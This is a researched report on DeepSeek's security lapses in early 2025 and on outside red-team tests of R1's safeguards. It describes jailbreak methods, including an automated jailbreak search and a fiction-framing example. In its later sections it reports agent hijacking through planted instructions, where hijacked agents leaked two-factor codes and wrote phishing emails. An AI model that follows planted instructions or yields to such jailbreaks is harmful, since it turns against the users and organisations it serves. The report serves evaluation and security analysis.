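# DeepSeek's security lapses and outside tests of its safeguards, January to February 2025

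## DeepSeek in January 2025 and what outsiders examined

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 (R1), a "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A week later DeepSeek's chatbot was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Security researchers began probing the company's servers, app and model in the same days that several governments began restricting DeepSeek. The US Navy and the Pentagon imposed restrictions before the best-known security finding was public.

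### The company, the model and the market

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, which uses AI to predict market trends (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 for a side project and launched DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer still owned the company when R1 came out, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

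DeepSeek (2025) said in its release notice that R1 was on a par with OpenAI's o1 model in mathematics, programming and reasoning. People could use R1 that day on DeepSeek's website or through its paid programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to DeepSeek's servers. They could also download R1's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them.

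Investors cared mostly about cost. DeepSeek claimed to have used less than $6 million worth of computing power, a figure that some industry observers doubted. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on Monday 27 January, wiping out nearly $589 billion of market value. It also gives that Monday as R1's release date, but R1 came out a week earlier.

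Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) cited the data firm Sensor Tower for the DeepSeek app's launch on 10 January, ten days before R1, and said the app ran on an older model, DeepSeek-V3. Another account dates the app's launch to 25 January. On DeepSeek's website, users reached R1 through an option labelled DeepThink. Someone chatting with DeepSeek in late January was therefore not necessarily using R1, and flaws in the app were separate from flaws in the model.

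### Service, app and weights

Critics often used "DeepSeek" to mean both the company's online service and its models. Davies's *DeepSeek*, a country-by-country survey for Euronews, listed Italy among the governments that had "banned DeepSeek-R1". But the Italian order barred two DeepSeek companies from processing the personal data of people in Italy through their service. It did not stop a firm in Milan from running R1 on its own server.

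This report distinguishes between DeepSeek's hosted service, its mobile app and its open weights. The hosted service is everything that runs on DeepSeek's computers, whether people reach it by website, app or API. The mobile app connects to that service, but it is also a program on the user's phone and can have its own faults. The open weights are files that people can download and then run without any contact with DeepSeek.

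If a civil servant pastes a draft memo into the DeepSeek app for a summary, how safely the memo travels from the phone depends on how DeepSeek built the app. Krebs on Security's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek AI App* (2025) relayed warnings about this. The memo then arrives on servers in China. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, stresses that it goes there directly, with no European subsidiary in between to hold or filter it. An outsider might get at the memo if DeepSeek secures those servers badly, Chinese officials might ask for it, and DeepSeek might train later models on it. Using the website instead of the app would remove only the worry about how the app sends the memo.

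If a firm downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers, its staff can paste in the same memo without DeepSeek ever receiving it. BGR, a technology site, made this point in late January and noted that phones could not run R1. An open database at DeepSeek cannot expose the firm's text, and Chinese officials cannot get it by pressuring DeepSeek, though the firm still relies on its own security to protect it.

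The firm does take on the risks of the model's behaviour. If it builds a customer chatbot on R1, a customer may get it to give instructions for a scam. If it lets R1 read and act on incoming email, an attacker can hide commands in a message that make the software act against the firm, which security researchers call agent hijacking. Christakis adds that downloading the model carries a risk. The security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but it found altered copies that could run arbitrary code as soon as someone loaded them. Another company, HiddenLayer, pointed out that the official configuration requires a setting that permits outside code to run.

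In a third, less visible case, a company builds its own branded app on DeepSeek's API. What its customers type still goes to DeepSeek, but under DeepSeek's privacy policy, that company is responsible for telling them what happens to their data.

DeepSeek's openness also misled some people about its hosted service. Anyone can inspect the model's weights, but they don't show who reads the chat logs in China. In Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025), Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at Yale, argued that the open release was something of a check on how DeepSeek handled data. That is hard to accept for the hosted service, and the same article reported that American privacy experts did not know what happened to data in China.

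### Security lapses and weak safeguards

A security lapse lets outsiders reach data or systems that should be closed to them, putting the users whose data is exposed at risk. The clearest example is the DeepSeek database that the cloud security company Wiz found open on the internet and disclosed on 29 January, as reported in Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a 'rookie' cyber error*. The operator can usually fix such a lapse quickly, and the fix closes it for everyone.

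Weak safeguards are a different failing from a leak of user data. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. If they are weak, the model will readily explain how to write ransomware, for example, which exposes no user's data but endangers the people the ransomware hits. Weak safeguards are also harder to fix, because DeepSeek can update its own servers but not the copies of R1 that others have already downloaded.

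Some safeguards are separate from the model. When an NPR reporter asked the chatbot about Taiwan's sovereignty, it began to write an answer, which then vanished and was replaced by a notice that the question was beyond its scope. That looks like a filter on the service acting after the model had started to reply. The downloaded model would not have that filter, so testing it can give different results from testing the hosted chatbot. The location of the servers was neither a security lapse nor a safeguard failure, because DeepSeek had said that the service sent data to China.

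One look is enough to establish that a database is open. Safeguards take more work to measure, and the people who do it have their own vocabulary:

- **Red-teaming** is testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The companies Cisco and Enkrypt AI both did this to R1 soon after its release.
- A **jailbreak** is a way of putting a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. A tester might ask for a scene in a novel in which a chemist explains a synthesis, when the plain question has failed.
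- The **attack success rate** is the share of harmful requests for which the tester obtained an answer counted as harmful. If 60 out of 200 requests get one, the rate is 30%.
- **HarmBench** is a public set of 400 harmful requests, which researchers use so that different models face the same questions.

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which requests the tester chose, whether the tester added jailbreaks, how many attempts each request got, and who or what judged the answers. Testers also use the term for different kinds of attack. The Finnish security company WithSecure's rate for R1, for example, measured how often the model followed planted instructions, which is closer to a test of agent hijacking than to a test of whether the model refuses harmful questions.

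### Storage in China and Chinese law

DeepSeek disclosed where it stored users' data. In January, BGR quoted its privacy policy as placing users' information on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". Christakis writes that the policy in force at the European launch, dated 5 December 2024, contained nothing about storage, but this seems to be a mistake. On 30 January, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was already citing the policy's statement about storage in China in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025).

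In the 14 February version of its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2025) kept the sentence about storing user data in China and repeated the point in a new section for European users. It also reserved the right to share user information with law enforcement agencies and "public authorities" where it believed in good faith that this was necessary, and to keep information for as long as it needed to provide the service. In its February 2026 policy, DeepSeek (2026) still tells users that it collects, processes and stores their data in China.

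DeepSeek collected chat histories, device details, IP addresses and keystroke patterns, but Michigan Public noted that ChatGPT, Claude and the large social networks gathered a similar amount of data. Foreign governments saw DeepSeek as different because the Chinese government could make demands of it.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 says organisations and citizens must "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) pointed out that the law doesn't define "intelligence work" or give people an explicit right to refuse. The drafters removed the word "enterprises" from an earlier draft but kept "organizations", and Tanner thought it unclear how much relief companies would get from the change.

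The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security bodies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2021). A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (very roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and the managers responsible face fines too.

Both laws limit officials' powers on paper. Officials must follow "strict approval procedures" before they obtain data under Article 35. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also requires respect for human rights and gives a right to report agencies that exceed their powers. But Tanner found no procedure for halting an improper demand or suing over one, and a foreign ministry cannot check how the approvals work in practice. The South Australian Government (2025) had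 this in mind when it warned its agencies about "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government".

The provisions above create a duty to hand over data on request, not a standing connection to DeepSeek's servers. Some reporting went further, with Davies telling readers that Chinese law lets intelligence agencies access any data shared on mobile and web apps. As of Michigan Public's report at the end of January, there was no public evidence that Chinese officials had used DeepSeek to obtain Americans' personal information. Sacks added that Beijing already had an enormous amount of such data from hacking and commercial brokers.

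China's Foreign Ministry rejected the suspicion on 6 February. Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. This does not really address the worry, which is about demands that Chinese law allows. Moving the servers abroad would not have settled the matter either, because the duty in Article 7 falls on the organisation, and the service's operator is a Hangzhou company. For a government deciding what its staff could paste into a chatbot, the possibility of such demands was enough cause for concern, whether or not DeepSeek's security was flawed.

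### Main events, 20 January to 28 February 2025

Most of the American dates below come from Inside Global Tech, and the last comes from a Montana Department of Justice memo (2025). Taiwan's date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*. Lim (2025) reported the South Korean blocks in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*, and Davies reported the Australian ban and the pause in South Korean downloads.

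- **20 January:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **24 January:** The US Navy tells its members not to use DeepSeek.
- **27 January:** The app reaches the top of Apple's US chart and technology shares fall.
- **28 January:** The Pentagon starts blocking DeepSeek, and Italy's regulator asks the company for information.
- **29 January:** Wiz discloses the open database.
- **30 January:** Italy orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.
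- **31 January:** Taiwan, Texas and NASA restrict official use.
- **4 February:** Australia bans DeepSeek from government systems and devices.
- **6 February:** South Korean ministries block access, and Krebs on Security reports on the mobile app.
- **7 February:** Two members of the US House introduce the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act.
- **10 February:** New York State bans the app from government devices.
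- **11 February:** Virginia does the same.
- **14 February:** DeepSeek updates its privacy policy.
- **15 February:** New downloads of the app stop in South Korea.
- **27 February:** Montana's attorney general bans DeepSeek from the state justice department's devices.

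## What outsiders found in DeepSeek's live systems

### The open database

In January 2025, as DeepSeek became famous, researchers at Wiz checked how much of the company's infrastructure an outsider could reach. They began with its subdomains, the separate addresses under its main web address, and found about 30 accessible from the internet. Most hosted expected content, such as the chatbot, a status page and instructions for programmers.

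The researchers then looked for open ports, the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443. Two of DeepSeek's subdomains also accepted connections on ports 8123 and 9000, which led to a database running on ClickHouse, open-source software for storing and searching large volumes of logs. The database required no password. Using ClickHouse's browser page for queries, the researchers ran the command that lists a database's tables and got the full list. Wiz said finding the database took minutes.

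One table, named log_stream, held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, two weeks before R1's release. Logs are records of a program's activity, and these included users' chats in plain text, API keys (secret strings that work like passwords between programs), references to internal services, and the layout of folders on DeepSeek's servers.

Wiz reported that anyone who connected to the database had full control of it. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured it, an intruder might also have copied passwords and files from the server and got further into the company's systems. Wiz did not test whether this would work. It says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, though its researchers must have read some entries to describe them. According to CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*, their queries pulled up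 chat histories and keys, so the exposure of that data is well established.

DeepSeek closed the exposed database quickly after Wiz reported it. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said this took less than an hour, according to Al Arabiya's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web* (2025); CyberScoop reported "within hours". Wiz's researcher Gal Nagli described the discovery in a post on 29 January, according to The Stack's *DeepSeek left API keys, plaintext logs exposed in easily found database*. DeepSeek did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Closing the database would not have disabled any keys that someone had already copied, and Wiz did not mention in its post whether DeepSeek replaced them.

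The post also doesn't establish whether anyone else got in. According to Al Arabiya, Luttwak said Wiz believed others had found the database too, because it was so simple to find. That is a reasonable guess, but he offered no evidence for it. It is also unclear how long the database was open. The date of the oldest log entry doesn't settle this, because DeepSeek could have been keeping logs for some time before outsiders could reach them.

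Some later accounts inflated the numbers. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) describes a leak involving two databases and data "belonging to over one million users". Wiz counted log entries and gave no figure for users or conversations. Each entry records an event inside the software, so one chat message can produce several entries, and many entries contain no chat. Wiz also described a single database, which people could reach at two addresses. The headline of TechRadar's *DeepSeek security breach* also used the plural "databases", although the article described one.

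### The iPhone app

On 6 February, NowSecure (2025), a Chicago company that tests mobile apps, published an inspection of DeepSeek's iPhone app. Its staff ran the app on real phones, monitored what it sent over the network and examined its code. These tests could reveal faults not apparent from the privacy policy, but not what happened to data after it reached a server.

The most serious fault was that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, over plain HTTP, when a user first opened it. iPhones have a protection called App Transport Security that stops apps from sending sensitive data this way, but DeepSeek's developers had switched it off for the whole app. Someone who controlled a network the data passed through, for example by hacking an internet provider, could read the data or change it on the way.

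The unencrypted data included the phone's language setting, its operating system and an identifier for the organisation behind the app. A second request contained much more information about the device, some of it compressed and encrypted. NowSecure acknowledged that no single item was highly risky but was concerned about what someone could learn by combining many of them.

The chats themselves seem to have been sent more securely. In NowSecure's list of addresses that the app contacted, the ones for logging in and chatting all use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. BGR nevertheless reported that the app sent chats over an unsecured connection. This was an easy misreading because NowSecure's summary listed prompts among the data at risk without separating them from the device data.

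NowSecure also found that the app used Triple DES, an outdated encryption method, with a key written into the app's code, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. In the function that NowSecure traced, this encryption protected a user ID that the app had generated, so breaking it would not by itself have exposed anyone's chats. The app also left sensitive data in a file on the phone, which could have done more damage to an individual user. NowSecure's summary lists usernames, passwords and encryption keys as insecurely stored. An attacker would generally need the unlocked phone in hand to get at the file.

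The app also sent data about the device and its performance to Volcengine, a cloud platform that belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The app's tracking data included the phone's name, which often contains the owner's name. NowSecure looked up a Volcengine address that the app used and found that it pointed to a location in the United States and to an American telecoms company, Level 3 Communications. NowSecure argued that ByteDance might still move the data to China or read it from there. This is possible, but the test followed the data only as far as the American address. Some other addresses that the app contacted were in China. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was just renting ByteDance's cloud service or sharing information more widely.

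NowSecure urged organisations to remove the app and suggested they run the model themselves or use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft. In a statement quoted in AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers*, NowSecure co-founder Andrew Hoog left open whether the faults were intentional. NowSecure's report contains no reply from DeepSeek. By late April, DeepSeek had fixed several security flaws that foreign media had criticised, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The newspaper did not identify the flaws.

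### Login code linked to China Mobile

Feroot Security, a Canadian company that looks for threats in websites' code, examined the program that DeepSeek's website loads in a user's browser at login. The programmers had made part of it very hard to read. When Feroot deciphered that part, it found links to identity-checking systems owned by China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. In 2019, US regulators refused China Mobile permission to operate in the United States on national security grounds.

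The Associated Press took the finding to two academic security experts, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at the University of Calgary. Both confirmed the links, according to *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025). Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some people or some ways of logging in. It might, for instance, support a login option for China Mobile's own subscribers. None of the testers analysed the mobile app. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not answer the agency's emails.

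The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Feroot's chief executive, Tsarynny (2025), wrote in *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* that the code "could potentially" send login information to China Mobile. Silicon UK's headline, *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile*, dropped the "could". In April, the US House Select Committee on the CCP announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party". According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the route the committee meant was infrastructure connected to China Mobile.

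In the report itself, the House Select Committee on the CCP worded the claim slightly differently, writing that DeepSeek funnels the data "to the PRC". DeepSeek told users in its privacy policy that it stored their data in China, which supports this version of the claim. But the code that Feroot found does not establish that DeepSeek delivers the data to the Communist Party.

### What South Korea's regulator established

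Unlike the security companies, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission could question DeepSeek and ask for documents. It announced its preliminary results on 24 April 2025. Radio Free Asia reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data from users in Korea to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February. DeepSeek had not asked for users' consent or disclosed the transfers in its privacy policy.

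One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate behind Volcengine. NowSecure had seen device data going to Volcengine. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had also sent the company what users typed into the chatbot, which is far more revealing than device data such as a phone's language setting.

DeepSeek gave the regulator a more detailed response than it had given any of the security companies. It acknowledged the transfers and said it had used Volcano's cloud service to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience. It added that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations and would not use the data for marketing. The regulator did not accept that any of this required sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of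 Data* gives the date as 10 March, but Korea JoongAng Daily, Radio Free Asia and a Reuters report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* all give April.

The figure of 1.5 million affected users, which Radio Free Asia attributed to the regulator, may count the same people more than once. The service had about 50,000 daily users for roughly a month, and 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million. If the regulator reached its estimate that way, it counted a person who used the app every day as 30 users, and the number of different people could be much lower.

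DeepSeek's privacy policy had alarmed many people by listing users' keystroke patterns and rhythms among the data it collected. During the inquiry, the company told the regulator that it had never collected them in any country and had written the clause before deciding what the service would collect, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. DeepSeek then removed the clause. The explanation is the company's own, but none of the technical findings above contradicts it.

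The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for transfers abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek accepted these recommendations and notified the regulator of its compliance on 28 April, according to Christakis and Raj, and it resumed new downloads the same day. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance partial. The case stayed open for follow-up checks, and Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists it as concluded on 27 November 2025.

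### Data flows and state access

These inspectors saw an open database, device data going to a ByteDance platform, and login code that pointed to China Mobile. The Korean regulator added that users' prompts had gone to a ByteDance affiliate. None of the inspectors reported seeing Chinese officials obtain a user's data. Claims linking these findings to the Chinese state usually rest on the laws that oblige Chinese companies to cooperate with the authorities.

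In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, called DeepSeek's transfers of German users' data to China unlawful, partly because Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to data that Chinese companies hold (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Kamp did not cite a case in which the authorities had used those rights, but European law did not require one. DeepSeek had to show that users' data had equivalent protection in China, and Kamp did not find its evidence convincing. On 6 May, her office had asked DeepSeek to bring the transfers into line with the law, stop them or withdraw its apps from the German stores, but DeepSeek did none of these.

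The technical findings affect how much there is to worry about. When DeepSeek passes prompts to a second Chinese company, officials can approach two companies instead of one. While the database was open, any country's intelligence service could have read the logs without making a legal demand.

### How unusual the lapses were

A company in any country could have made most of these mistakes. Wiz argued that the immediate dangers in AI come from basic errors such as leaving a database open, and that many AI companies had grown too fast for their security to keep up. NowSecure called DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique" and noted that many apps collect device data in the same way. Feroot found that the login code collected details that could identify a user's device, but Tau pointed out that technology companies around the world do this for security and advertising.

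These remarks include no numbers. Wiz's post covers only DeepSeek, and NowSecure did not report running the same tests on ChatGPT's app. Their findings show that DeepSeek's security was poor in several places, but not whether it was worse than that of other young AI companies. Still, leaving a database of users' chats without a password is a bad failure by any standard, even if DeepSeek's rivals had similar problems.

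The evidence is firmer for comparing how the companies handled personal data. Nam Seok, who led the Korean investigation, said that services such as ChatGPT also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to tell users or get their permission. DeepSeek also gave users no way to keep their prompts out of its training data, though its competitors did, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. It added an opt-out on 17 March, after the regulator raised the matter.

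OpenAI at first had some of the same faults. Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, citing poor information for users and inadequate age checks. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed. Christakis and Raj judge DeepSeek more harshly because it launched after that case had shown AI companies what regulators expected. Their harsher judgment seems fair for the missing privacy information, but the case offered little guidance on securing a database.

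Wiz, NowSecure and Feroot all sell security products, and finding flaws in a well-known company's systems attracts customers. NowSecure twice invites readers of its report to get in touch about testing their own apps. The companies had reason to choose DeepSeek over a more obscure firm and to describe their findings in strong terms, as NowSecure did when its summary made the risk to prompts sound greater than its tests had shown. The observations themselves are better supported. DeepSeek shut the database after Wiz's warning, two academics confirmed the China Mobile links, and NowSecure published the script it had used to examine the app's encryption so that others could repeat the test.

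## Tests of whether R1 refused harmful requests

While Wiz and NowSecure were examining DeepSeek's systems, other researchers were sending harmful requests to R1. The best-known result came from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, whose attacks worked on every request they tried. They published it on 31 January, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*.

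### Cisco's 50 requests

Cisco's team drew 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random and gave each one to a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. The program found a jailbreak for every one. The team set R1's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to 0 so that others could reproduce the results. Software checked whether R1 had refused, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

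Cisco counted a request against R1 as soon as its search software found a jailbreak that worked. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't mean that R1 answered every harmful question when asked plainly, and Cisco published no figure for plain questions. Its statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" made this easy to miss. Dyos described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but it used 50 harmful requests and software that searched for a way to get each one answered.

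Cisco ran the same search on five other models and published the scores in a chart:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

Some reports got these scores wrong. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives the correct score for Gemini but lists Claude's as 26%, which was o1-preview's score. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives Claude's correct score of 36%.

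Cisco contrasted R1 with "other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance", though one of them, Llama, refused only two requests. Futurism's *DeepSeek Failed Every Security Test* noted that Llama had done badly, and quoted Alex Polyakov, head of the security company Adversa AI, as saying that every model can be broken with enough effort.

Because the test used only 50 HarmBench requests, the 95% confidence interval for its result of 50 successful attacks out of 50 runs from about 93% to 100%. If attacks on R1 succeeded for 93% of all HarmBench requests, they would still succeed for every request in a random sample of 50 about one time in 40.

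The comparisons between models are less certain. Cisco's description suggests that every model got the same 50 requests. If so, R1 and Llama differed on only two, both of which Llama resisted. If the two models were equally weak, both differences would favor the same model half the time by chance (p = 0.5), so the test gives no good reason to think that R1 was weaker than Llama. R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven requests, all of which GPT-4o resisted. Chance would make all seven favor the same model only about 1.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.016), so R1 probably was weaker than GPT-4o. Claude and o1-preview resisted 32 and 37 requests, far too many for chance to explain.

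Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It did not test this idea, which would have required comparing models that differed only in how they were trained. If anything, Cisco's own scores are evidence against the idea. Cisco blamed reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) and step-by-step reasoning, but o1-preview is also a reasoning model and had the best score of the six, while Llama, which isn't one, did about as badly as R1. Cisco blamed distillation too, but by Cisco's own description, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models out of R1, which could not have weakened R1 itself. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little work into safety training.

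### Enkrypt AI's lower figures

Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025), also from January, covers more kinds of failure than Cisco's test. The first column of figures below shows how often Enkrypt AI's attacks on R1 succeeded. The other columns show how many times more vulnerable R1 was than each rival.

| Type of output | R1 | Against o1 | Against Claude 3 Opus | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
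| Harmful content | 45% | 11 times | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Weapons-related content | 13% | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 2.5 times | Claude produced almost none | 4.5 times |
| Bias | 83% | similar | 3 times | similar |

The summary of the company's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), a web version of the same study, lists the 11-fold difference from o1 among its key findings but omits the 2.5-fold difference from GPT-4o. Since R1 complied with harmful requests 45% of the time, these multiples imply rates of about 4% for o1 and 18% for GPT-4o. A reader who saw only the larger multiple would have overestimated how unusual R1 was. R1's 83% for bias, the worst-sounding result, is a poor argument against DeepSeek in particular because the two OpenAI models did about as badly.

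Enkrypt AI used "insecure code" to mean malicious software, but the example it printed is a request for a program that stays in a computer's memory after it finishes, an ordinary technique from the days of DOS. Its example of weapons-related content is a question about how a chemical warfare agent reacts with DNA, which is textbook biochemistry and would not help anyone make the agent. The company also counted cybersecurity questions in the weapons category. These examples suggest that Enkrypt AI sometimes counted attacks as successful too readily, but they are too few to show how many of the successes were this mild. The text of the report doesn't give the number of requests behind each percentage, so readers cannot work out a margin of error.

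Cisco's 100% attack success rate and Enkrypt AI's 45% can both be right, because the two teams used different requests, attacks and scoring methods. The number of attempts also makes a large difference. If each attempt has an independent 45% chance of working, at least one of five will work about 95% of the time, and at least one of ten more than 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that a model refuses once is more likely to fail again, but repeated attempts will still produce a higher success rate than single attempts.

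Cisco and Enkrypt AI both sell products that protect AI systems, and both recommended that kind of protection in their reports. Their commercial interest shows more in how they presented the results than in the measurements. Cisco's chart includes the 96% for Llama and the 86% for GPT-4o, which weaken its claim that DeepSeek was an outlier.

### Other early tests

AppSOC, another company that sells a security product, ran 6,400 tests on "a version of" R1, according to ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025). HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* lists failure rates of 91% for jailbreaking, 93% for malware, 86% for planted instructions and 68% for toxic output. The toxic output rate is ten times Enkrypt AI's rate for toxic language, so at least one company must have measured something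 quite different from what its label suggests. HotHardware also averaged AppSOC's six categories into an overall failure rate of 81.8%, which means very little because it mixes refusals of harmful requests with factual errors and weaknesses in the software supply chain.

Some testers used smaller models instead of R1. DeepSeek had trained these models to imitate R1 and released them too, and they run on much cheaper machines. The security company Qualys tested one with 8 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and reported that it failed more than half of the company's jailbreak tests. Results like this apply to the model tested, and R1 might do better or worse.

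The same caution applies to *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025), the most carefully documented of the early comparisons. The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 because their computers could not run anything larger. They put 1,260 unsafe requests to it and to a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. The requests covered 14 subjects in a balanced mix of writing styles and kinds of persuasion, with no automated search for jailbreaks. Another language model, GPT-3.5, classified the replies, and the researchers checked by hand those it marked unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe replies from the DeepSeek model (11.98%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.19%). They did not check the replies marked safe, so both counts may be too low.

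The tenfold gap comes partly from comparing a model without a filter to a service with one. OpenAI's programming interface rejected 565 of the requests, or 44.8%, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted all of those as safe. They ran the DeepSeek model on their own server without such a filter. They also had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme, which they disclosed.

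Their earlier results for GPT-4o make a fairer comparison, because OpenAI had no such filter in place when they tested it. Before anyone checked the replies by hand, the judging model had marked 79 of GPT-4o's replies as unsafe, against 161 of the DeepSeek model's. That is about twice as many, close to the ratio of 2.5 that Enkrypt AI found for harmful content with the full R1. The similar ratios give some support to both results, although the two teams tested different DeepSeek models.

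In early February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Schneider's ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" in his company's test of whether models withhold information relevant to bioweapons. He said it had no blocks at all, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025). Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the interview also covered tighter US controls on chip exports. Amodei gave no data that others could check. His account is also hard to reconcile with Enkrypt AI's 13% for weapons-related content, though Anthropic may have asked different questions, or Enkrypt AI may have counted only detailed answers. His remark deserves some weight because Anthropic tests many models, but much less than a published result.

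### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 in 2025, and compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST called R1-0528 the most secure DeepSeek model, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

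CAISI's result supports Cisco's central finding, since CAISI used its own requests and a common attack technique, and DeepSeek's model still complied almost every time. The results for American models differed much more. GPT-4o complied with 86% of Cisco's requests in January, but by September the American models CAISI tested complied with only 8% of its requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models by then, which probably resisted better, but Cisco had also used a more persistent attack. The two tests can't show how much of the change came from each.

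CAISI also tested whether planted instructions could hijack AI agents in a simulated workplace. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the leading US models. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to pass on users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

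The Trump administration had ordered CAISI's evaluation as part of its AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick greeted the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". Some of CAISI's tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. But the jailbreaking result fits what Cisco found eight months earlier using a public set of requests.

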